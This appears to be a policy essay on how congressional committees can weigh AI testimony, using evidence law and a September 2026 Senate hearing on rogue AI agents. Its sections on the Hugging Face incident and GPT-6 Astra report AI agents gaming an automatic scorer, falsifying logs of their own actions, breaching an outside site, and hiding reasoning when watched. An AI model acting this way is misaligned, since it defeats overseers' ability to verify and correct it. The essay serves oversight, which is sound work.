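People seldom say things that hurt their own interests unless they believe them. US courts rely on this in Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets a jury hear an out-of-court statement by someone who is unavailable to testify if the statement was so damaging to that person's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

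In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court narrowed the rule to the parts of a confession that hurt the speaker. Police had found cocaine in a man's rented car, and he admitted knowing about it but said it belonged to Williamson. Lawmakers can divide testimony in the same way. A developer may hurt itself by testifying that its model could help someone make a weapon. If it adds that Congress should therefore license companies that build such models, that recommendation may help it, and deserves no extra credit for accompanying the admission.

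A statement deserves more weight the less likely the witness would have been to make it if it were false. For example, if a developer would report a clean safety test 95% of the time when the test was clean and 60% of the time when it was not, its report multiplies the odds that the test was clean by only about 1.6. If the developer would admit to a serious incident 50% of the time when there had been one and 1% of the time when there had not, an admission multiplies the odds that an incident occurred by 50.

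Amodei's biology warning is weaker as a statement against interest than it looks. Although it invited regulation, it also advertised how powerful his company's models were becoming.

OpenAI made a more convincing admission when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Blumenthal (2026), it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" and showed signs of hiding its reasoning when it detected that someone was watching. OpenAI had no obvious reason to make this up, since the disclosure gave a senator grounds to attack the product in the week of its launch.

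In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. This admission was also damaging, but the hack was already public and somebody else might have traced it to OpenAI. The first account was incomplete. According to Casar (2026), later investigations found about 1,200 agents coordinating through an improvised message board. Some 700 of them took part in the attack, far more than OpenAI's early disclosures had suggested. An admission is good evidence that the events it describes happened, but poor evidence that nothing else did.

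A personal sacrifice shows a witness's sincerity, but not their accuracy. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the terms. Even so, *AI 2027*, which he later co-wrote, forecast faster progress than has occurred.

### What a false statement can cost

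Legal penalties also give witnesses a reason not to lie, but each law has gaps:

| Law | What it covers | Penalty | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal perjury law | Saying under oath something material that the witness does not believe | Up to five years in prison | Unsworn testimony, honest mistakes |
| Federal false-statements law | Knowingly misstating or concealing a material fact in a committee's investigation or review, under oath or not | Up to five years in prison | Probably private briefings to one office, and replies to members who write on their own |
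| House Truth-in-Testimony rule | Nongovernmental witnesses disclose related federal grants and contracts, foreign government money, and any role as a fiduciary (such as a director) of an interested organisation | None of its own | Shareholdings and private funding; the Senate has no equivalent rule |
| Securities law | Material falsehoods told to people buying or selling shares | Damages, fines, and prison for wilful fraud | Falsehoods that would not matter to an investor |
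| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Materially false or misleading statements by frontier developers about catastrophic risk from their models, or how they manage it | Up to $1 million per violation | Reasonable statements made in good faith; only developers with over $500 million in annual revenue face the penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | False statements and missing safety reports by large frontier developers | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Does not take effect until 1 January 2027 |

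None of these laws punishes a forecast merely for being wrong. To convict Amodei of perjury over "substantial risk", prosecutors would have to prove that he did not believe there was one.

A witness can also leave a false impression without breaking the law. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered that his company had once had one in Zurich, but didn't mention that he had had one too. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction because the answer was literally true, and said it was the questioner's job to follow up. A senator with only a few minutes may not be able to follow up. Amodei's answer about Google's search engine was similarly narrow, though nothing suggests that he was hiding a plan.

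The false-statements law covers more because it does not require an oath. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty under it in 2018 over a written statement to two congressional committees investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election. But OpenAI sent its August 2026 reply about the Hugging Face attack to members of Congress who had written without a committee's authority, so the law probably did not apply. A committee chair could make a false answer much riskier by asking the same questions in a formal investigation.

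Anthropic took on new risks of this kind when it filed to go public on 26 October 2026 (*Fortune*, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg*). Investors who buy in a public offering can sue the company over a material falsehood in its registration documents without proving that it meant to deceive them. Opinions get more protection. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an honest opinion is not false just because it turns out wrong, though it can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis.

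Companies also have a reason to list every danger in these documents, because investors find it harder to sue over a disclosed danger. So even an alarming warning in Anthropic's filing is not a statement against interest. Committee staff should compare the filing with what Anthropic's executives tell Congress, and ask why if the company stresses a danger in one but plays it down in the other.

SB 53 comes closest to regulating the kind of statement lawmakers hear, and it applies to exaggerated risks as well as understated ones. Its wording is not limited to published documents, so it might cover testimony, but a company would probably argue that a state cannot regulate what people tell Congress. Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty. The law covers only developers, so academics and campaigners can misstate the same risks without breaking it. Congress could override both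 state laws.

### Evidence that only the witness has

Penalties for lying deter a witness only if someone might discover the lie, which is unlikely when the witness holds all the evidence. The officials were uneasy after Amodei's private biology briefings, which shows that the results were alarming but not that they were sound. Amodei told senators in 2023 that Anthropic was starting to share such findings with other AI companies. The subcommittee could have asked those companies whether the results were sound, since they had the expertise to check them and a commercial reason to dispute bad ones.

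After the Hugging Face attack, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, requested a briefing from OpenAI on 3 August 2026 (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI*, 2026). A week later, Ramirez and Rep. Greg Casar led a letter asking the Speaker for open hearings with AI chief executives (Rep. Greg Casar's office, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026). A briefing can include details that would help other attackers if made public, but it usually leaves no record. If a committee keeps a confidential transcript, it can at least compare what it was told with later events.

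Companies can also choose when to release good news. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 October, the date of a critical letter from twenty House Democrats, OpenAI announced that its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours early in a replay. OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it ran this test. To judge the monitors, a committee would need to know how many false alarms they raise on ordinary days and whether they catch attacks their designers have not seen.

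Outside evaluators reduce this problem, but they work on terms that companies accept. METR's pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 was unusually thorough. The companies gave it access to their best internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and had no right to approve the public report. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR is frank about what it gave up in return:

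- A company could leave at any point before approving the release of its private information, and METR would not announce it.
- Companies could remove non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged a removal only if it thought it highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

METR says it depends on good working relationships with AI companies. This is easy to believe because admitting it doesn't help METR's reputation. METR is funded by donations, but the companies give it model access and computing credits. Losing a company's cooperation could therefore hurt METR more than losing a customer would hurt an ordinary auditor.

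A company's ability to leave an assessment unannounced matters most to a lawmaker. Suppose three of ten companies have serious problems and two of those three leave. The published report would cover eight companies and find problems at one, or about 13%, when the true share is 30%. METR did not reveal whether any company left. Committees can ask each developer whether it has ever withdrawn from an outside assessment.

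### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees who feel free to talk can tell lawmakers things that evaluators are unable to see. In 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They also complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

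The question came up again in October 2026, when news broke that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It gave no specifics in public, but told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with someone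 at Redwood Research, the other outside group that had investigated the attack.

In an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They say that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. They also write that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that senior people knew about the work. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

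OpenAI told Wang the reason was her access to an executive's email. She says the company gave her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She acknowledges opening a sensitive email by accident and says she reported it within minutes.

Both sides have an interest in their version, since the researchers would rather have been fired for their principles and OpenAI would rather have fired them for carelessness. The most reliable evidence is therefore some of what they say against themselves, including Wang's email and the fact that Balesni shared edited material outside the company. Both accounts could be largely true if the researchers followed common practice at OpenAI and that practice broke a written rule. The rules in force that August and the surviving messages would help settle the question, but any messages that have disappeared cannot, and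 the researchers can hardly object if people wonder what was in them.

A committee can learn something without settling the dispute. Future testimony depends on what the remaining staff believe, and Korbak and colleagues say that their former coworkers are now afraid to speak. They have an obvious reason to say so, but an unexplained dismissal would make most employees more careful. If few people at OpenAI complain about safety over the next year, that will be weaker evidence that all is well than it would have been before October.

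Legal protection would only partly help. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators, where Korbak and Balesni were talking. Bommasani and colleagues recommended protecting both whistleblowers and outside evaluators, but conversations between employees and evaluators need protection too.

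A committee can invite employees to speak to its staff in confidence. It can also subpoena them, which makes it easier for them to say they had no choice.

### When a company refuses access

Courts have long allowed people to draw conclusions from missing evidence. In *Graves v. United States* (1893), the Supreme Court said that if only one side can produce a witness who would clear up a question, and that side does not, jurors may presume that the testimony would have hurt its case. The federal rules for civil cases are stricter about lost electronic records. A judge can tell jurors to presume that the records were damaging, but only if the party that lost them intended to deprive the other side of them.

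How much lawmakers can infer from a company's refusal to disclose something depends on whether an honest company would have refused too. In its August reply, OpenAI did not release the logs of what its agents did or say how many times its models had got onto the internet without permission, and Casar complained about both. An honest company would have more reason to withhold the logs, which may contain trade secrets, stolen data or techniques that would help other attackers, than the number, which contains none of these.

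Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that the information a company is withholding is seriously damaging. If the company would refuse to release logs 60% of the time when they were damaging and 45% of the time when they were not, a refusal raises the estimate to about 36%. If it would refuse to give a simple count 60% of the time when the count was damaging and 10% of the time when it was not, a refusal raises the estimate to 72%. These percentages are guesses, but refusing to give a count is probably stronger evidence of damaging information than refusing to release logs. Committees should therefore ask for something harmless to release, such as a count, a date or a yes-or-no answer, before they ask for the logs.

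Evidence from partial access needs the same care. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate the attack, but only for a limited period. Casar says the period was 26 June to 13 July, while Blumenthal, citing the *New York Times*, says they got data on a single week. Either period excludes the agents' first breach of OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May, and METR listed whether the attack was part of a wider pattern as an open question. The findings are good evidence about the days the investigators could study, but lawmakers should not treat them as evidence that nothing similar happened in other weeks.

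A refusal does not show that the worst accusation is true. "Damaging" might mean embarrassing, expensive or dangerous, and a legislator who thinks a company is hiding a slow response to an alarm has learned nothing about what its models can do. The strength of the evidence also depends on who asked. Casar and his colleagues had no subpoena, so OpenAI could refuse them without breaking any law, and some companies routinely refuse such requests. Refusing a committee's subpoena is much stronger evidence because the company risks prosecution for contempt. Since August 2026, regulators in the European Union have been able to order a company to withdraw a model from the market (The Next Web, 2026), so a company risks more by refusing them.

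When a witness withholds evidence, the safest response is to give no weight to the claim it was meant to support. If a company says that its monitoring works but will not show anyone the results, lawmakers can treat the claim as if nobody had made it, without assuming that the monitoring fails. Repeated refusals are a good argument for a law that requires access for outside testers, but a much weaker one for banning the model.

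## What would the adapted test ask of a witness, and what would it have said of a 2026 hearing?

A senator has only a few minutes to question a witness, so a committee needs its questions ready before the hearing. The table below adapts the Daubert factors for this purpose. The adaptation is this reference's own, and no court or legislature has adopted it. Outside checking of any kind replaces peer review, because journals are too slow for claims about new models. The row on interest and access covers matters that a trial lawyer would normally bring out in cross-examination.

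| | Question to ask | Document to request | What adds weight | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testability | What result, by what date, would show that you are wrong? | The claim in writing, with its task, conditions, threshold, date and judge | An early sign that the committee can check within a year | "Could" or "may" with no probability |
| Error rate | How far off has this test been, or how have your earlier forecasts turned out? | The margin of error and the scores under other set-ups, or a list of every dated forecast the witness has made in public | A good record on the same subject | A list that contains only successes |
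| Outside checking | Who outside your organisation has tried to reproduce this, and with which version of the model? | The outsiders' report and the terms on which they got access | Outsiders who used the model freely and got the same result | A developer that chose what the outsiders could see |
| Acceptance | Do experts who reject your conclusion accept your method? | The best published criticism, with the witness's reply | Agreement between people who worked from different evidence | Agreement between people who share data or an employer |
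| Interest and access | What do you gain if we believe you, and what have you seen that we can't? | A list of funders, shareholdings and clients, and a list of what the witness is withholding and why | A claim that costs the witness something | A refusal to release something harmless, such as a count |

Staff should not combine the rows into a score, because different kinds of claims depend on different rows. For a claim about what a model can do now, outside checking matters most, since anyone with access can repeat the test. A forecast depends much more on testability and error rate. For claims about consequences, acceptance matters most, and the relevant field may be economics or policing, not computer science. A claim that does badly in every row still gets a hearing, but it should barely change the committee's view.

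### How strong the evidence needs to be

The same testimony can be strong enough to justify one law but not another. How strong it must be depends partly on what the law would cost, including any losses between discovering that it was a mistake and repealing it. Suppose a rule costs $2 billion a year. If Congress would repeal a mistaken rule after one year, the mistake costs $2 billion. If repeal would take five years, it costs $10 billion, and the harm the rule is meant to prevent has to be about five times as likely to justify it. Legislators can therefore adopt an uncertain measure on weaker testimony if they give it an expiry date.

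A Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 produced proposals at both ends of this range. It was about "rogue" AI agents, meaning AI systems that work through tasks on their own and do things their developers never intended. The subcommittee that held it otherwise deals with disasters, the District of Columbia and the census, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026). Five witnesses testified under oath: Chris Painter, president of METR; Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies AI models that deceive people; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University; Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos; and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

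Three of their proposals in the table come from LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, and the last comes from Kokotajlo's *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026). The judgements about cost and evidence are rough.

| Proposal | Cost, and how easily Congress could undo it | Evidence that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Developers disclose their incident logs to third parties (Kokotajlo) | Low, and easy to repeal | One well-documented incident that outsiders learned about late |
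| Independent researchers test models inside each company, with an employee's level of access (Hobbhahn) | Moderate. Repeal ends the access, but the researchers keep what they learned | Evidence that shorter and narrower visits miss important things |
| Developers pay for serious injuries that their agents cause, even if nobody was careless (Ohm) | Little until someone is hurt, though it may put developers off releasing useful products | Evidence that agents can do serious damage that nobody intended |
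| Developers cut AI research from about half of their computing power to, for example, 10% (Kokotajlo) | Very high. Ground lost to foreign rivals might never come back | A forecast of automated AI research from people with good records, and separate evidence that it would make AI hard to control |

Irreversible harm is a fair reason to act on a lower probability. Kokotajlo could argue that a country can recover from losing its lead but perhaps not from losing control of AI. Legislators would still need evidence for both parts of that argument. Senator Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if America did, while Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let AI agents operate unchecked. None of the five witnesses testified as an expert on China.

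### What happened at Hugging Face

Much of the hearing was about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how it came about. OpenAI was testing an unreleased prototype and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. It ran the models without the kind of safeguards it puts on public models, and let some of them reason for far longer than its customers can. Some of the problems may have been impossible to solve.

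The agents turned a file-sharing system into a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the hardest 22%. Within hours of finding one another, they had a way to produce the answer to any problem without solving it. The remaining obstacle was the automatic scorer, which might detect the cheating. They put most of their effort into fooling it, including a large project to alter the logs of their own actions. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

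OpenAI did not notice for about a week. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and on 17 July OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. On 20 July it found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

Early accounts also got the motive wrong. The Decoder reported that the agents had wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research, whose investigators could read the agents' reasoning, corrected this. A committee that held its hearing in July would have heard the wrong explanation, probably from honest witnesses.

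### Painter's figures

Painter's written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), begins by stressing the need for facts about "what we have actually observed from AI systems". His evidence is strong mostly because he kept to what METR had observed. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports his testimony that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 joined the message board and that about 700 took part in the attack.

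The figure of 700 agents deserves a lot of weight. TechSpot reports that Hugging Face itself reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, so the committee does not need to take OpenAI's word that the attack happened. The number of agents does depend on data from OpenAI, but OpenAI would have preferred a smaller number.

The figure of 10,000 agents is less certain, because the investigators' written report refers to tens of thousands. The share that took part in the attack was 7% if OpenAI launched 10,000 agents and about 2% if it launched 30,000. Neither percentage is very informative, since many agents may never have found the message board. About 58% of the agents that did find it joined the attack, which is more worrying. But that figure comes from one incident in which copies of a couple of models read the same messages, so it is closer to a single observation than to 700 independent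 ones.

METR's access also limits what Painter's evidence can support. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, worked at OpenAI for six days. Forlini reports that OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. To read every transcript in six days, each investigator would have had to read about 70 a day.

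Kokotajlo told the senators that there had been several rogue swarms, at least one of which seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. He compared METR's position to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes. He was right that METR's investigation was limited, though Platformer points out that nobody required OpenAI to publish this much detail. Painter's figures are therefore strong evidence about one week in July but weak evidence about how often such things happen, and they easily justify a rule on reporting incidents.

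### Two forecasts of automated AI research

Hobbhahn told the subcommittee that leading laboratories could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. In Liu's account the forecast includes "could", so it can't be called wrong if 30 September 2028 passes without one. His reasons are more informative. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), he writes that Claude made the code for training a small model run 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. He also says Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

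These figures show fast progress, but speeding up code is one task with a clear score, the kind AI does best. The 26% is Anthropic's own figure, and "leads" could mean Claude chose the experiment or ran one a person had chosen. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

Hobbhahn has a short but good record. In early 2025 he and three co-authors predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. Meserole (2026), in testimony published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called this "largely on point". Success in forecasting one benchmark a year ahead is only modest support for his forecast about replacing researchers. Apollo also has an interest in his recommendations. He asked Congress to require outside evaluators and better monitoring,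 and Apollo's website lists monitoring among its work and advertises a tool called Watcher. His forecast deserves a little weight, and would deserve more if he had given a probability.

On another subject, Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret, and Hobbhahn gave his most memorable answer, "Minus 12 months." He explained that researchers had seen an OpenAI model the previous year whose reasoning was partly not in English and not fully understandable. He was describing something that had already happened, and he could support the claim by showing the transcripts. But METR and Redwood worked out the motives of agents in July 2026 largely by reading their reasoning, so a good deal of it was still legible. A senator who remembered only the three-word answer might conclude that reading a model's reasoning is already pointless,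 although Hobbhahn was urging Congress to preserve the ability to do so.

Kokotajlo put the chance that AI companies will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028 at about 50%. This is better testimony because it gives a probability and a date. However, a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so it can't improve or damage his record. He also needs to say what counts as the whole process. His group's test for an automated coder, whether a company would rather lose its human staff than its AI, would also work for researchers.

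His record suggests that the date may be a little early. Progress on the measurable predictions in *AI 2027* ran at about three-quarters of the forecast pace. At that rate, the 27 months from the hearing to the end of 2028 would become 36, ending in September 2029. But he helped to calculate that shortfall and has probably already allowed for it, so a committee that adjusted his date again could be correcting for the same error twice.

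Others have given similar dates. According to Lermen (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put a 60% chance on AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted a fully automated research system by 2028. These forecasts are less independent than they seem, since Kokotajlo used to make forecasts for OpenAI and all three probably reason from similar evidence. But Clark and Pachocki work for companies trying to build such a system, while Kokotajlo calls the idea "a recipe for disaster". People with opposing aims have less reason to bias their dates in the same direction, so their agreement is still some evidence.

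What would happen next is much less certain. The think tank IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automated research, but says that people understand less about how much automation would speed up AI development or what risks it would bring. It still favours some preparatory steps. Kokotajlo's forecast deserves moderate weight, enough to justify letting outsiders into the laboratories but not, by itself, cutting research computing by four-fifths.

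He did give Congress a useful way to check whether the companies really slow down. If they do, he said, the trend lines of their progress towards automated research will bend downwards. A committee could hold the companies to that, as long as someone else plots the trend lines.

### Altman's empty chair

The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said he had invited Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI told Roll Call (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026) that it received the invitation on the Friday, five days before the hearing, and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

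Most chief executives would probably decline at such short notice, whether or not they had something to hide. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 30% chance that OpenAI is hiding something serious. Suppose the senator also thinks Altman would decline 90% of the time if it were and 80% of the time if it were not. His refusal would raise the 30% estimate to about 33%. The dozens of meetings should bother the senator more, because private meetings usually leave no transcript.

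An engineer who had worked on the test might have been a better witness than Altman. Getting companies to testify does not guarantee an answer either. Gioino (2026) reported in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* that, at a New York City Council hearing five days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was.

| Claim or event | Follow-up question | What would settle it |
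|---|---|---|
| Painter: about 700 agents took part | What did METR ask to see and not get? | A count from the complete logs, starting in May, by investigators with no limit on dates |
| Hobbhahn: automated AI researchers within two years | How likely is it, and what would people still be doing? | Whether, by 30 September 2028, an outside evaluator has watched an AI take research projects from idea to result without help |
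| Kokotajlo: about 50% by the end of 2028 | What are your figures for the end of 2027 and the end of 2030? | The state of the leading laboratories on 1 January 2029, judged by a definition agreed in advance |
| Altman's refusal | For OpenAI: how many times have your models reached outside systems without permission? | OpenAI's response to a formal demand for the number |

Gaudette's testimony received less attention but was the easiest to check. Liu reports his account of a hacker who used AI against a water company in the Mexican city of Monterrey. The AI steered the hacker towards the network that runs the equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords, but the attack failed because the company had changed its default passwords. Dragos sells protection against such attacks, so a story in which a free precaution worked is unlikely to help its sales much. Gaudette said AI was "compressing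 time and lowering the barrier to entry", not inventing new kinds of attack, and the UK's cyber agency reported much the same in November.

### Making the questions routine

Most of this would cost little but take some discipline. Witnesses could file up to five numbered claims with their usual written testimony, giving a date and a probability for each forecast. The claims would have to be due about a week before the hearing, because staff cannot do much with a document that arrives the day before. In 2023, filing claims this way would have kept Amodei's condition about safeguards attached to his biology warning.

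Staff could then put the claims in a public register and, each year, score the ones that have come due. The Government Accountability Office would be a good place to keep it, since the office serves both parties and would remain in charge when committee chairs change. The register should cover every committee, because the same warning can appear in more than one place. Kokotajlo told the Senate that the industry might mistake "duct tape that will fall off later" for a real fix, and the same words were in Gioino's headline about the hearing in New York. A legislator who saw both could easily count one warning twice.

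The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a committee of both chambers because of the danger of automated AI research. Such a committee would be more likely to revisit old forecasts than a subcommittee whose next hearing may be on an unrelated subject.

Written questions work best before a hearing. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hawley sent OpenAI 16 written questions about the Hugging Face attack and gave it until 1 October to reply. The hearing was on 30 September. Some of the questions concerned the restrictions on independent investigators. If the deadline had been a week earlier, senators could have compared OpenAI's answers with Painter's account while he was testifying.

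Committees also need an opposing expert, whose job is to find weak points in the testimony. She would read the numbered claims in advance and get ten minutes to question the witnesses, though she would not have to disagree with them. LaCasse reports that the witnesses at this hearing mostly agreed that advanced AI would outgrow its developers' control, and that the senators disagreed mainly about policy, especially towards China. An economist who studies what slows research down could have asked Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo whether a shortage of computing power would hold back automated researchers.

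Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, federal judges can go further and appoint a neutral expert whom both sides may question. In 1996 a judge handling thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed a panel of four scientists, who reported in 1998 that the evidence did not show that implants caused disease throughout the body. Two years is far too long for a question about one AI model. A standing list of experts with security clearance would be better for AI, because they could look at withheld results and tell a committee within weeks whether those results support the company's claim.

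Some questions need an investigation rather than a hearing. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), the Brennan Center urged the government to evaluate systemic failures with regulation in mind. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of misbehaviour by AI agents. Both would give a committee firmer evidence than testimony.

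### Borrowing from climate science and intelligence

Other people who advise governments have already had to agree on words for uncertainty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and US intelligence analysts both attach numbers to their phrases, the analysts under a rule called Intelligence Community Directive 203:

| IPCC phrase | Probability | Intelligence phrase | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
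| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |

The two scales define ordinary words differently. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" on the intelligence scale but not on the IPCC's. The IPCC's categories also overlap, so a scientist using them can correctly call an event with a 95% chance "likely". The intelligence scale suits testimony better because it has one phrase for each probability. Neither scale includes "substantial risk" or "could".

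Witnesses should give the number every time they use a term like "very likely", because readers forget definitions. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people took the IPCC's "very likely" to mean well under 90%, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped.

Both systems also separate the probability of an event from confidence in the evidence. IPCC authors rate their confidence by how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. The intelligence directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Separating the two would have helped with Kokotajlo's forecast. He gave automated research by 2028 the same 50% probability as a coin landing heads, but new evidence could change his forecast much more than the odds on the coin.

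Neither system settles who should check the claims. The Office of Technology Assessment did this for Congress until the 1990s, and usually set out options instead of recommending one. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, which concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect missile defence in space was too remote to base policy on. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, but it refused after outside reviewers supported Carter. The office could stand up to the executive branch partly because both parties sat on its board. But its full studies often took more than a year, so a revived office would be more useful for checking methods and old forecasts than for judging the newest model.

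The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who must have no ties to AI developers. The panel can send the EU's AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and it can ask the European Commission to demand information from the developer. Neither the old American office nor any witness at the September hearing had a comparable way to get a company's records. The panel is a model for giving experts that access, but it advises regulators and does not screen testimony to the European Parliament.

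### Objections

**The test favours witnesses with data and lawyers.** A large developer can supply test results, margins of error and an outside report, and have a lawyer word its claims, while a former employee may have only a memory of what happened. At the September hearing, Kokotajlo's statement about other rogue swarms was less well documented than Painter's figures, at least partly because OpenAI had limited what investigators could examine. A committee that gave weight only to documents would have rewarded OpenAI for setting those limits.

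If someone fails to produce a document they hold, that should count against them, and staff can help a witness who has no lawyers write down a checkable claim. This answers only part of the objection, because a committee will still learn most about the incidents that companies allow other people to document, and only a legal right of access would change that.

The test could discourage candour, because a witness who knows that staff will score her forecasts in public may retreat into "could", and a company's lawyers will certainly advise her to. But lawmakers would give vague claims little weight, so she would lose influence by hedging. Giving probabilities also protects honest witnesses, because someone who gave an event a 20% chance has not made a mistake when it fails to happen. Independent experts seem able to accept public scoring, as Kokotajlo publishes dates and grades his own predictions.

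The objection is stronger for executives. Altman declined to appear even when no register existed, and a register would give companies that already prefer private meetings another reason to avoid public ones. A subpoena can bring an executive to the hearing but cannot make him say anything useful. The test would probably make companies somewhat less candid.

Legislators will use the test selectively. A senator who wants strict rules will ask the industry's witness for an error rate and let an ally's forecast pass, and a senator who opposes them will do the reverse. Petitioners used the Information Quality Act in much the same way, to challenge whichever science was inconvenient. Giving every witness the same form before the hearing, and leaving the scoring to the Government Accountability Office, would make the bias easier to see but would not remove it, because nobody can make legislators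 read the forms or care about the scores. This objection holds up better than the others, but it is a reason to expect less of the test, not to reject it, since senators already question witnesses selectively.

**The test can delay action.** Someone who opposes a bill can always ask for one more document, and the implant panel took two years. The day before the September hearing, the White House announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding". A legislator who waits for better evidence is relying on promises like these in the meantime.

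The test sets how much weight a claim gets and is not a condition for acting. The July breach, which investigators had documented by the end of August, was enough to support a rule on disclosing incident logs. The objection would hold only if a committee turned the table into a checklist that every claim had to pass, which opponents of regulation would have good reason to suggest. A committee can prevent this by setting the date of its vote before it sends out the first question, and then voting on whatever evidence has arrived.
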